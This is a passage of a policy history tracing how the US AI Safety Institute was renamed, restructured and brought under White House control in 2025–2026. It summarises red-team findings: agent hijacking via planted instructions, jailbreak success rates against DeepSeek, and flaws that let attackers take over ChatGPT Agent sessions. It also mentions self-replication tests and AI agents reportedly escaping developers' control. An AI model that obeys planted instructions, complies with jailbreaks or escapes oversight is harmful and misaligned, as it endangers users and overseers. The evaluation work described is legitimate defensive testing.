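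The institute then missed an international AI summit in Paris. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration cancelled planned trips by representatives of the institute, along with those of other Commerce officials and Homeland Security officials, and sent people from the White House science office instead. Because the cancellations were not limited to the institute, its absence is weaker evidence of hostility toward it than it looks. The absence was still symbolically awkward, since Harris had announced the institute around the time of the first summit in the series, Britain's summit on AI safety.

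Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance made several of the complaints against AI safety in one speech. He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors, which was also Cruz's argument against the Senate bill. He also brought up the Gemini pictures and attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for "policing so-called misinformation".

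He drew a useful distinction between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and keeping an adult from "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". The institute's guidance on misuse is almost entirely about preventing harm of the first kind.

Vance never mentioned the institute. He promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten Americans, which would first require someone to measure those capabilities. Near the end he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". Listeners could have found support in the speech for either closing the institute or keeping it.

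The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. That fairly describes his main target, binding foreign law, but an American office that offered voluntary tests was a much less obvious target.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Within days Britain's Labour government, which did not share the Republicans' history with the word "safety", renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the office would not work on bias or freedom of speech, Tech Policy Press reported.

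### The dismissals that mostly did not happen

The most serious threat to the institute in 2025 came from a personnel rule. On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy for the civil service, sent agencies a memo suggesting they consider firing "probationary" employees. These employees, mostly people who recently joined the government or changed jobs within it, are much easier to dismiss than other staff. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation because the office was so new, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank.

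On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its employees. Axios expected the cuts to gut the institute and the office distributing CHIPS Act subsidies to chip manufacturers. The Hill reported that managers had already told some employees they would lose their jobs.

Supporters defended the institute mainly on grounds of security and competition. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He said the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, who led the advocacy group ARI, called the cuts "a gift to China".

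They could also quote the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who at his confirmation hearing in late January had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and praised its scientists' understanding of AI. He wanted AI policy to follow the "light-touch model" of cybersecurity, in which NIST writes standards and companies adopt them voluntarily. Kelly had described her office in similar terms.

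On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number it had reportedly planned to dismiss. Axios (2025) found that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. The personnel office had revised its memo to clarify that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone.

| | Threatened in February 2025 | Dismissed in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST as a whole | 497 | 73 |
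| CHIPS offices | More than half the staff | 42 |
| Technical staff | Included 74 postdoctoral researchers | None |

The March dismissals therefore cannot have removed Paul Christiano, whose job was to design and run tests, even though he had joined the government in April 2024 and was probably still on probation. If officials had seen the institute as an outpost of effective altruism or a censorship office, the dismissals would have been about as easy a chance as they could get to empty it. But NIST seems to have protected technical staff in general, so the decision to spare the institute's technical staff may have had nothing to do with what anyone thought of the institute.

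### The rewritten partner agreement

In early March, NIST also sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement, as Wired first reported.

Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes the main changes to NIST's agreement with members. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which repeats the language of Trump's January order. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce.

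Wired also reported that NIST removed the task of developing tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label synthetic material, and asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

These edits matched the partisan charges more closely than anything else the administration did to the institute that year. The "woke AI" complaint was about fairness, and tools that detect synthetic content were loosely connected to the censorship complaint. The edits also removed "AI safety" from the list, even though most of the institute's safety work concerned neither subject.

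Smith, who directs a programme on responsible AI at Berkeley, objected that fairness is a matter of whether a product works. She and her colleagues had found that ChatGPT's replies showed poorer comprehension and were more demeaning when people wrote in varieties such as Indian or African American English. In another study she worked on, women made up 16% of the financial analysts in pictures made by image generators, compared with about 44% of actual financial analysts in the United States.

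The second result suggests that fairness and accuracy are not always opposed. Gemini wrongly showed Vikings as Black because Google had pushed the model towards diversity, while the pictures of financial analysts showed too many men because nobody had corrected a bias learned from the training pictures. A researcher looking only for "ideological bias" might report the error about Vikings and ignore the one about analysts.

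Smith's argument is weaker where people disagree about what fairness requires, such as whether a bank should lend to two groups at equal rates. Republicans had reason to want NIST to stay out of such disputes. But "ideological bias" is no easier to define than "fairness", and NIST had put the administration's preferred phrase into a scientific contract. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, observed that the change raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape the way an agency that guards its apolitical reputation evaluates AI.

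The terminology changed faster than the work. By June 2025, NIST was describing the group in a leaflet, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), as an "AI R&D consortium" with more than 290 members. In May 2026, the agency formally renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that they had slowed.

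NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six groups for the new consortium. One restarts the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security. Another supports ARIA, the testing programme that Cruz's staff had accused of looking for "speech harms". A third will work with the intelligence services' research agency to study the limitations of language models, including bias and misinformation, so that intelligence analysts can rely on the models. NIST had removed terms for several of these subjects from the members' agreement a year earlier.

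Members may publicly describe their participation only in words that NIST has approved. In 2023, the approved sentence referred to "trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use". It now refers to "innovative and secure" development.

### The new name and mandate

The administration nearly kept "safety" in the institute's name. Before the renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that officials planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same duties as before, including work with other countries. Nobody has explained publicly why officials dropped the word before the announcement. Its use in the draft shows that at least some Trump administration officials did not find it toxic.

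On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes the statement in full.

Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the institute, and his claim that it limited developers is hard to reconcile with its standards and agreements, which were voluntary. Developers might have felt pressure to comply, but he didn't say that any had. Although he had just called national security a disguise for censorship, he then said that the renamed office would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

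The table compares the office's duties under Biden with those Lutnick's department gave it. NIST's current page for the office lists the new duties but uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI".

| Change | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Voluntary agreements to test companies' models | The same, as industry's "primary point of contact" in government |
| Kept | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers | The same, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
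| Kept | Voluntary guidance for developers | Guidance on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Kept | Work on tests with other federal agencies | The same, including the defence, energy and intelligence agencies |
| Dropped | Guidance on marking and detecting AI-generated content | Not listed |
| Dropped | "Mitigating algorithmic discrimination" as a speciality | Not listed |
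| Changed | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad |
| Added | | Comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and tracking the use of foreign ones |
| Added | | Searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. FedScoop described its primary role as "more or less the same". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". FedScoop's description is more accurate for testing, which took up most of the institute's effort, while Carvao's better fits the international work.

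According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly had wanted the institute to work with allied governments so that companies faced similar expectations wherever they operated. The new office, CAISI, was to argue against foreign rules and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. Tech Policy Press complained that CAISI seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, and questioned what would become of the network that linked safety institutes in different countries. It conceded that the old institute had also been a way for the United States to assert itself.

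The word "demonstrable" in the mandate may turn out to matter more than the name. Tests can show that a model finds flaws in software or corrects a novice's mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Loss of human control, the danger that most worried Christiano, is harder to demonstrate before it happens, and the mandate doesn't mention it. The wording gave critics as different as Cruz and Emily Bender some of what they wanted, since both had dismissed such dangers as speculative.

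The new mandate doesn't rule out studying loss of control, however. NIST introduces its three examples of demonstrable risks with "such as", so other risks could qualify. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, like the one Christiano's centre ran on GPT-4, produces a result that anyone can inspect. A director could probably justify such work under the mandate but wouldn't have to pursue it.

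### The Action Plan's assignments

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Besides asking NIST to edit its risk framework, the White House gave CAISI a good deal to do:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that build them;
- assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence;
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points;
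- help the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, develop ways to interpret AI systems, control them and protect them from attack;
- help other federal agencies learn to run their own evaluations.

The White House also wanted agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers, which suggests it didn't see the office's experts as the problem.

In July the White House assigned the institute to work with DARPA on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, and "AI control", which covers methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Both are central subjects of AI safety research, and people connected to effective altruism helped develop them. Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety in February, but the White House was now requesting some of the field's most characteristic work, under other names and for reasons of defence and reliability.

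CAISI also continued to work with companies under the agreements from 2024, including on security testing that would have fit in under Kelly. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

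### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek, which gives away the weights of its models (the numbers that make them work), had become famous that January by matching some American models at what it said was a far lower cost.

The evaluators found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

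The security results were more striking. Hijacking tests place malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When the evaluators used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%.

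That last test measures how often a model refuses to help, and a model that refuses more requests scores higher for safety. Andreessen had called this kind of behaviour censorship. The secretary overseeing CAISI had also complained of censorship in June, but in September CAISI counted refusals as a strength of American products. The two views are compatible if the requests are for things like malicious software, which is how the institute had treated the matter from the start.

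The evaluators went further into questions of opinion when they tested political content. They found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. To measure this, someone had to decide which claims were misleading and judge whether each answer repeated them. Critics had feared the institute would make this kind of judgment under Biden, but its draft guidance at that time included no such test.

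There are good reasons to treat this case differently. Chinese law requires companies to keep their models in line with the state's positions, so the evaluators were looking for the effects of government censorship. They reported what they found and did not ask an American company to suppress anything. But the technique would work just as well on claims about American elections or vaccines. Preventing that depends on who directs the office and what they ask it to measure, as it did under Kelly.

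Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. When a secretary uses a measurement agency's findings this way, buyers abroad may suspect that the agency set out to reach them. Publishing the figures helps to reduce that suspicion, and other laboratories can repeat much of the work because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The office has continued this work, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

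### Which charges the changes answered

The administration responded most directly to the complaint about "woke AI", removing fairness from the partner agreement and leaving discrimination out of the new mandate. Bias had been a minor part of the institute's early work, so these changes affected little of what the office had been doing.

Lutnick's actions on censorship fell well short of his statement. He dropped the work on authenticating content, but the June mandate doesn't include guardrails for speech or more openness about officials' dealings with companies, the two protections Cruz's staff would recommend in September. The mandate also confirms the office as the companies' main contact in government, so a critic who feared in 2024 that officials would privately pressure developers had the same reason to fear it in 2025, under different officials.

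The complaints about effective altruism led to even less change. Critics had asked who was paying borrowed staff, and members of the House Science Committee had wanted open competition for research grants, but neither the January orders nor the new mandate addresses outside money. However, the preference for "demonstrable" risks partly addresses the scientific objection that the field spent too much time on dangers nobody could measure.

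The instruction to oppose foreign regulation more closely resembles earlier criticism, as Cruz had warned in his letters against importing European AI policy. But no critic had accused the institute of paying too little attention to Chinese models, which became the subject of its most visible new work. That work fits the case the institute's supporters made to Congress in 2024, which rested on competitiveness and national security. Lutnick announced the change in the language of the institute's opponents, but its Republican sponsors would have recognised the new mission.

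## Dismissals, Anthropic and White House control in 2026

After officials took "safety" out of the institute's name, Republican critics of AI safety increasingly targeted Anthropic, which warns about AI's dangers more loudly than any other leading developer. Critics had already traced the company's links to effective altruist donors. In April 2026, the institute's new director reportedly lost his post because he had once worked at Anthropic. The same month, an Anthropic model so alarmed security officials that the White House began looking for ways to examine advanced models before their release. The institute already did that work, but Trump put other agencies in charge.

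### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

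Ted Cruz had made much the same argument about AI companies in general when he opposed the Senate bill in 2024, and Sacks applied it to Anthropic. He was right that Anthropic wanted regulation, which it openly called for. Its motive is harder to establish, because a company would ask for rules whether it sincerely thought AI was dangerous or wanted to burden smaller rivals.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes support from the LinkedIn co-founder, but Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his backing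 was unlikely to persuade Republicans that the company was neutral.

Anthropic's hiring made the partisan label easier to apply. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined the company after leaving government, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Kelly had signed Anthropic up for federal testing, and ethics rules exist to police that kind of move. But officials often join companies they have dealt with, and her later job is no evidence that she favoured Anthropic while in office. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner looked for earlier ties between Anthropic and people who had staffed Biden's White House.

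Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit on his temporary appointment, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the charge on his podcast in August, after another investor relayed a second-hand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company.

### The Pentagon dispute

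Anthropic and the Defense Department argued over a contract. Anthropic wanted assurance that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

Each side had a reasonable case. An elected government is accountable for how it fights, and military commanders cannot easily plan around a supplier's list of forbidden uses. But a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and a buyer who dislikes the terms normally chooses another supplier.

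In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and wrote on social media that the government "will not do business with them again!" He also called the company "woke", though the dispute involved autonomous weapons. Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step no administration had taken against an American company, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

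Hegseth announced that anyone doing business with the US military would have to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that he had no authority to go that far, and cites a Lawfare analysis that the designation was meant for foreign adversaries, not contract disputes. The newsletter also notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models the institute had found easy to hijack, had no such designation. The Center for AI Safety is an advocacy group that shares many of Anthropic's worries, but if the concern was really security, it is hard to explain why DeepSeek was not designated too.

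Anthropic sued in two federal courts. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's order to the agencies.

The institute had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024 but had no part in the dispute. The dispute affected it indirectly, because when hiring people with experience of frontier models, it now had to consider the White House's opinion of their last employer.

### Two directors in three months

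In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to run the institute. Within days he no longer had the job. There are two accounts of what happened.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's version appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, where Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go another way. The site later corrected the article, which had said that Burns would leave the institute.

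The two accounts conflict over whether Burns ever held the job. In November the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that he was "hired and then fired within days", which supports the Post. Commerce gave no reason for what happened, so its account does not contradict the Post's explanation. That explanation fits the timing, since Trump had told agencies to abandon Anthropic's products only two months earlier, and nobody has offered a better one. But it rests on unnamed sources, and it does not explain why Commerce chose Burns. His time at Anthropic was the most recent entry on his CV, so whoever chose him must have known about it. Probably the department did not consider it disqualifying and the White House did.

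Neither account mentions a conflict of interest, although Burns's recent employment at Anthropic was a legitimate ground for objection. The director oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters that involve a recent employer. A director who had to step aside from matters involving one of the field's most important companies would have been less useful. But such a concern would normally come up before an offer.

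Two years earlier, Paul Christiano's critics had quoted his forecasts and his views on pausing AI development, but in the accounts of Burns's removal, nobody objected to anything Burns had written or said about AI.

Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Within two weeks of his selection, the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. Together, these agreements gave the institute more access to companies than it had ever had. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that the institute had completed more than 40 model assessments by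 the time of the announcement.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes no explanation from him. A Commerce official said the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but in April the department had introduced him simply as the institute's "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

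Fall left after a June in which the White House restricted what the institute could publish and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models offline. There is no evidence that either event was the reason, though either might have made the job less attractive.

### Mythos and the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it was a "step up" from earlier ones and could break into poorly defended systems.

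Sacks also took the warning seriously. He said that whenever Anthropic frightened people, it was fair to ask whether this was part of its "Chicken Little routine", but that on hacking the danger was "more on the real side". He argued, without relying on trust in the company, that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, and then at combining several bugs into an attack.

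Within weeks, officials who had treated Anthropic as an enemy needed to talk to it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was reportedly already using Mythos, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what such models could do to banks. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, arranged to meet Amodei on 17 April. The White House was therefore repairing relations with Anthropic less than a week before news of the replacement of Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom it had reportedly rejected.

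Trump took longer to decide what to do about the models themselves. He postponed an order on AI oversight in May and signed a version on 2 June, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access to a model before its release. Under the final text, it asks for up to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

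The institute's testing agreements had already used the same basic idea. Trump kept the arrangement voluntary and stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence, but he divided the work among agencies that had not been doing it. The table is based on the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Task | Lead | NIST's part |
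|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consultation |
| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | NSA director | None named |
| Design the voluntary scheme for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consultation |
| Run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury, with NSA and CISA consulted | None named |

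The order does not mention the institute. Some officials thought it assigned a new group work the institute was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The agencies Trump chose included CISA, which Republicans had spent years accusing of censorship. In deciding which agencies to trust with AI, the White House evidently gave more weight to CISA's expertise in cyberattacks than to those accusations.

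A sound argument for putting the NSA in charge of tests of hacking ability is that its staff know how foreign governments break into networks. Much of that knowledge is secret, and an office with a $10 million budget could not reproduce it. Kelly gave a similar reason in 2024 for involving the government in testing at all. The order set up classified tests only for cyber abilities, while the institute's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, including those on biological and chemical weapons.

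In July, the White House announced the clearinghouse, a formal group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about flaws that AI had found and coordinate their response, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The institute had been the companies' "primary point of contact" in government since 2025, but they now had another one for cybersecurity, the subject that worried officials most.

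### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Bessent to say he was worried that users could jailbreak Anthropic's models. Jassy had reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because Amazon is a major investor in the company.

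The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it could not provide either model to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. Anthropic took both offline entirely.

Axios' *They screwed us* describes how the two sides fell out. Officials said Anthropic had known about the jailbreak, dismissed it and failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a person close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. The officials' complaint about the order is strange, because the order made cooperation voluntary. Their complaint about security was more serious, since weak safeguards would have made much of Mythos's hacking ability available to the public.

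Party loyalties also played a part. After the shutdown, Anthropic brought in a cybersecurity expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, the CISA director Trump had fired after the 2020 election, then praised the expert publicly, which made things worse, according to Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that the company had not appreciated "ideological differences". This suggests that who vouched for the safeguards affected how officials received the message, although it had no bearing on whether a user could jailbreak Fable.

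Lutnick cited national security to take an American product off the market, a year after complaining that it was used as a disguise for censorship and regulation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called the result "effectively" a licensing regime. The intervention was far stronger than anything the institute had attempted under Biden.

The institute helped end the dispute. Fall held technical meetings in Washington, and the institute's researchers tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. The institute's supporters had always wanted something close to this, a technical opinion that a company and the government could both use. But the public has only Anthropic's description of that opinion, because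 by then the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews.

### The halt in published reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The institute could still test models and share results inside government. According to the Journal, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

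That worry is a fair reason to withhold some details, because a report on which safeguards failed, and how, could help attackers. It is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether, since the institute could leave those details out and still tell buyers how models compare.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for openness in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let the institute continue its mission and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He cited its reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models. He based his argument on competition with China and the needs of American researchers, and did not mention Biden or AI safety as a cause.

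The halt was not complete. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, which evaluates a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and in hacking it matched an Anthropic model from February 2026, four months older. The evaluators also warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, however strong those are.

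That was still the newest assessment on the institute's page on 24 November, more than four months later. The institute may have produced later work. Aspen Digital mentions work by the British and American institutes on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-July. In October Scale AI itself published DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with the institute. The institute's public evaluations became rare after June, and the last one known to have come out under its own name was about a Chinese model.

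The White House also kept the new system secret. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn that the administration had then declined to hand over key records.

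In 2026 the government had more contact with AI companies than ever, under terms that outsiders could not read. Republicans had a particular reason to dislike this secrecy, because Cruz's staff had asked in 2025 for more openness about what agencies tell companies on matters affecting speech.

### "Super intelligence" and the second renaming

On 29 September, after AI agents had recently escaped their developers' control, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The institute, which had access to most of their models, would be an obvious choice to do the checking.

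The same day, he ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department said in *Super Intelligence* that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. NIST changed its main page on the subject by the following afternoon, and within a month the institute had its third name, CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence".

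This renaming is much weaker evidence of partisan feeling than the first one. In 2025 Lutnick singled out the institute and accused its old regime of censorship, whereas the 2026 change applied to every agency and left the institute's list of duties the same apart from the new initials. The wording is still odd, because the administration had removed "safety" from the office's name and now put in "superintelligence", one of the safety movement's own terms, as a compliment to the industry. The word was the title of a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and people who fear an AI takeover did much to popularise the term.

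### Reporting to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and relations with the industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had held that role until March. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump's priorities had moved far since Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

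The White House had come to see the institute's subject as important, but the institute had become weaker. It had gained testing agreements with three more companies and a role in settling the Anthropic dispute, but had lost two directors, its lead on the danger that worried officials most, and much of its freedom to publish. Its budget had not grown and was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

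On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity. They did not publicly identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The report is credible, but little public evidence supports it.

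Formally, the institute still reports through NIST to the commerce secretary. An informal chain of command can be harder to trace, because there may be no order for Congress to read or a court to review. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the public reports had stopped.

Some people see an advantage in the change, because an office close to the president could win attention and perhaps money, and the institute needs both. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked, though no example of that has come to light. A more specific danger is that a company whose models do worse than its rivals' may doubt that the tests were fair, even if they were, because the staff report to the White House. The institute now tests models from competing companies that include Anthropic, which the president has tried to ban from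 government, and xAI, whose owner was his largest donor in 2024.

In 2024 Cruz objected that political staff from the White House would run the institute. Under the reported arrangement, the institute's staff would answer to the White House during the tests.

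## Republican supporters of AI safety and the views of voters

On 23 May 2025, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Howard Lutnick to give the institute a larger role. He wrote the letter with Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat. Eleven days later, Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name. Like the Republicans who sponsored bills to establish the institute in law, Moolenaar was willing to support an office that Biden's administration had founded.

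### The China committee's letter

The two men wrote of a "strong national security need" to understand and predict China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025). They treated DeepSeek's R1 model, released that January, as a warning. Their committee's investigation had concluded that DeepSeek sent Americans' private data to China and altered its answers to comply with Chinese law. They wanted the institute to assess China's best models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent the theft of their technology, and plan for surprises. They also praised the institute's "unique technical expertise" and offered to discuss what resources it needed.

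Lutnick's June mandate included the first two of these jobs, and the institute did both when it evaluated DeepSeek that September. The committee may not have caused the change, because eleven days is a short time to rewrite an office's mandate and Commerce may already have planned it. But Moolenaar probably would not have asked for a bigger AI Safety Institute if he had considered it a censorship office.

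The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, later argued in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress should authorise the centre by statute to carry out the administration's priorities and protect its mission from "political turnover". Supporters of the 2024 Senate bill had wanted a law partly for the same reason, since a new president could undo Biden's work. The think tank presumably had the next Democratic president in mind.

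### The fight over state AI laws

The day before the China committee's letter, the House had narrowly passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to fit the chamber's budget rules. Under his version, states would have to give up regulating AI for ten years to get a share of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

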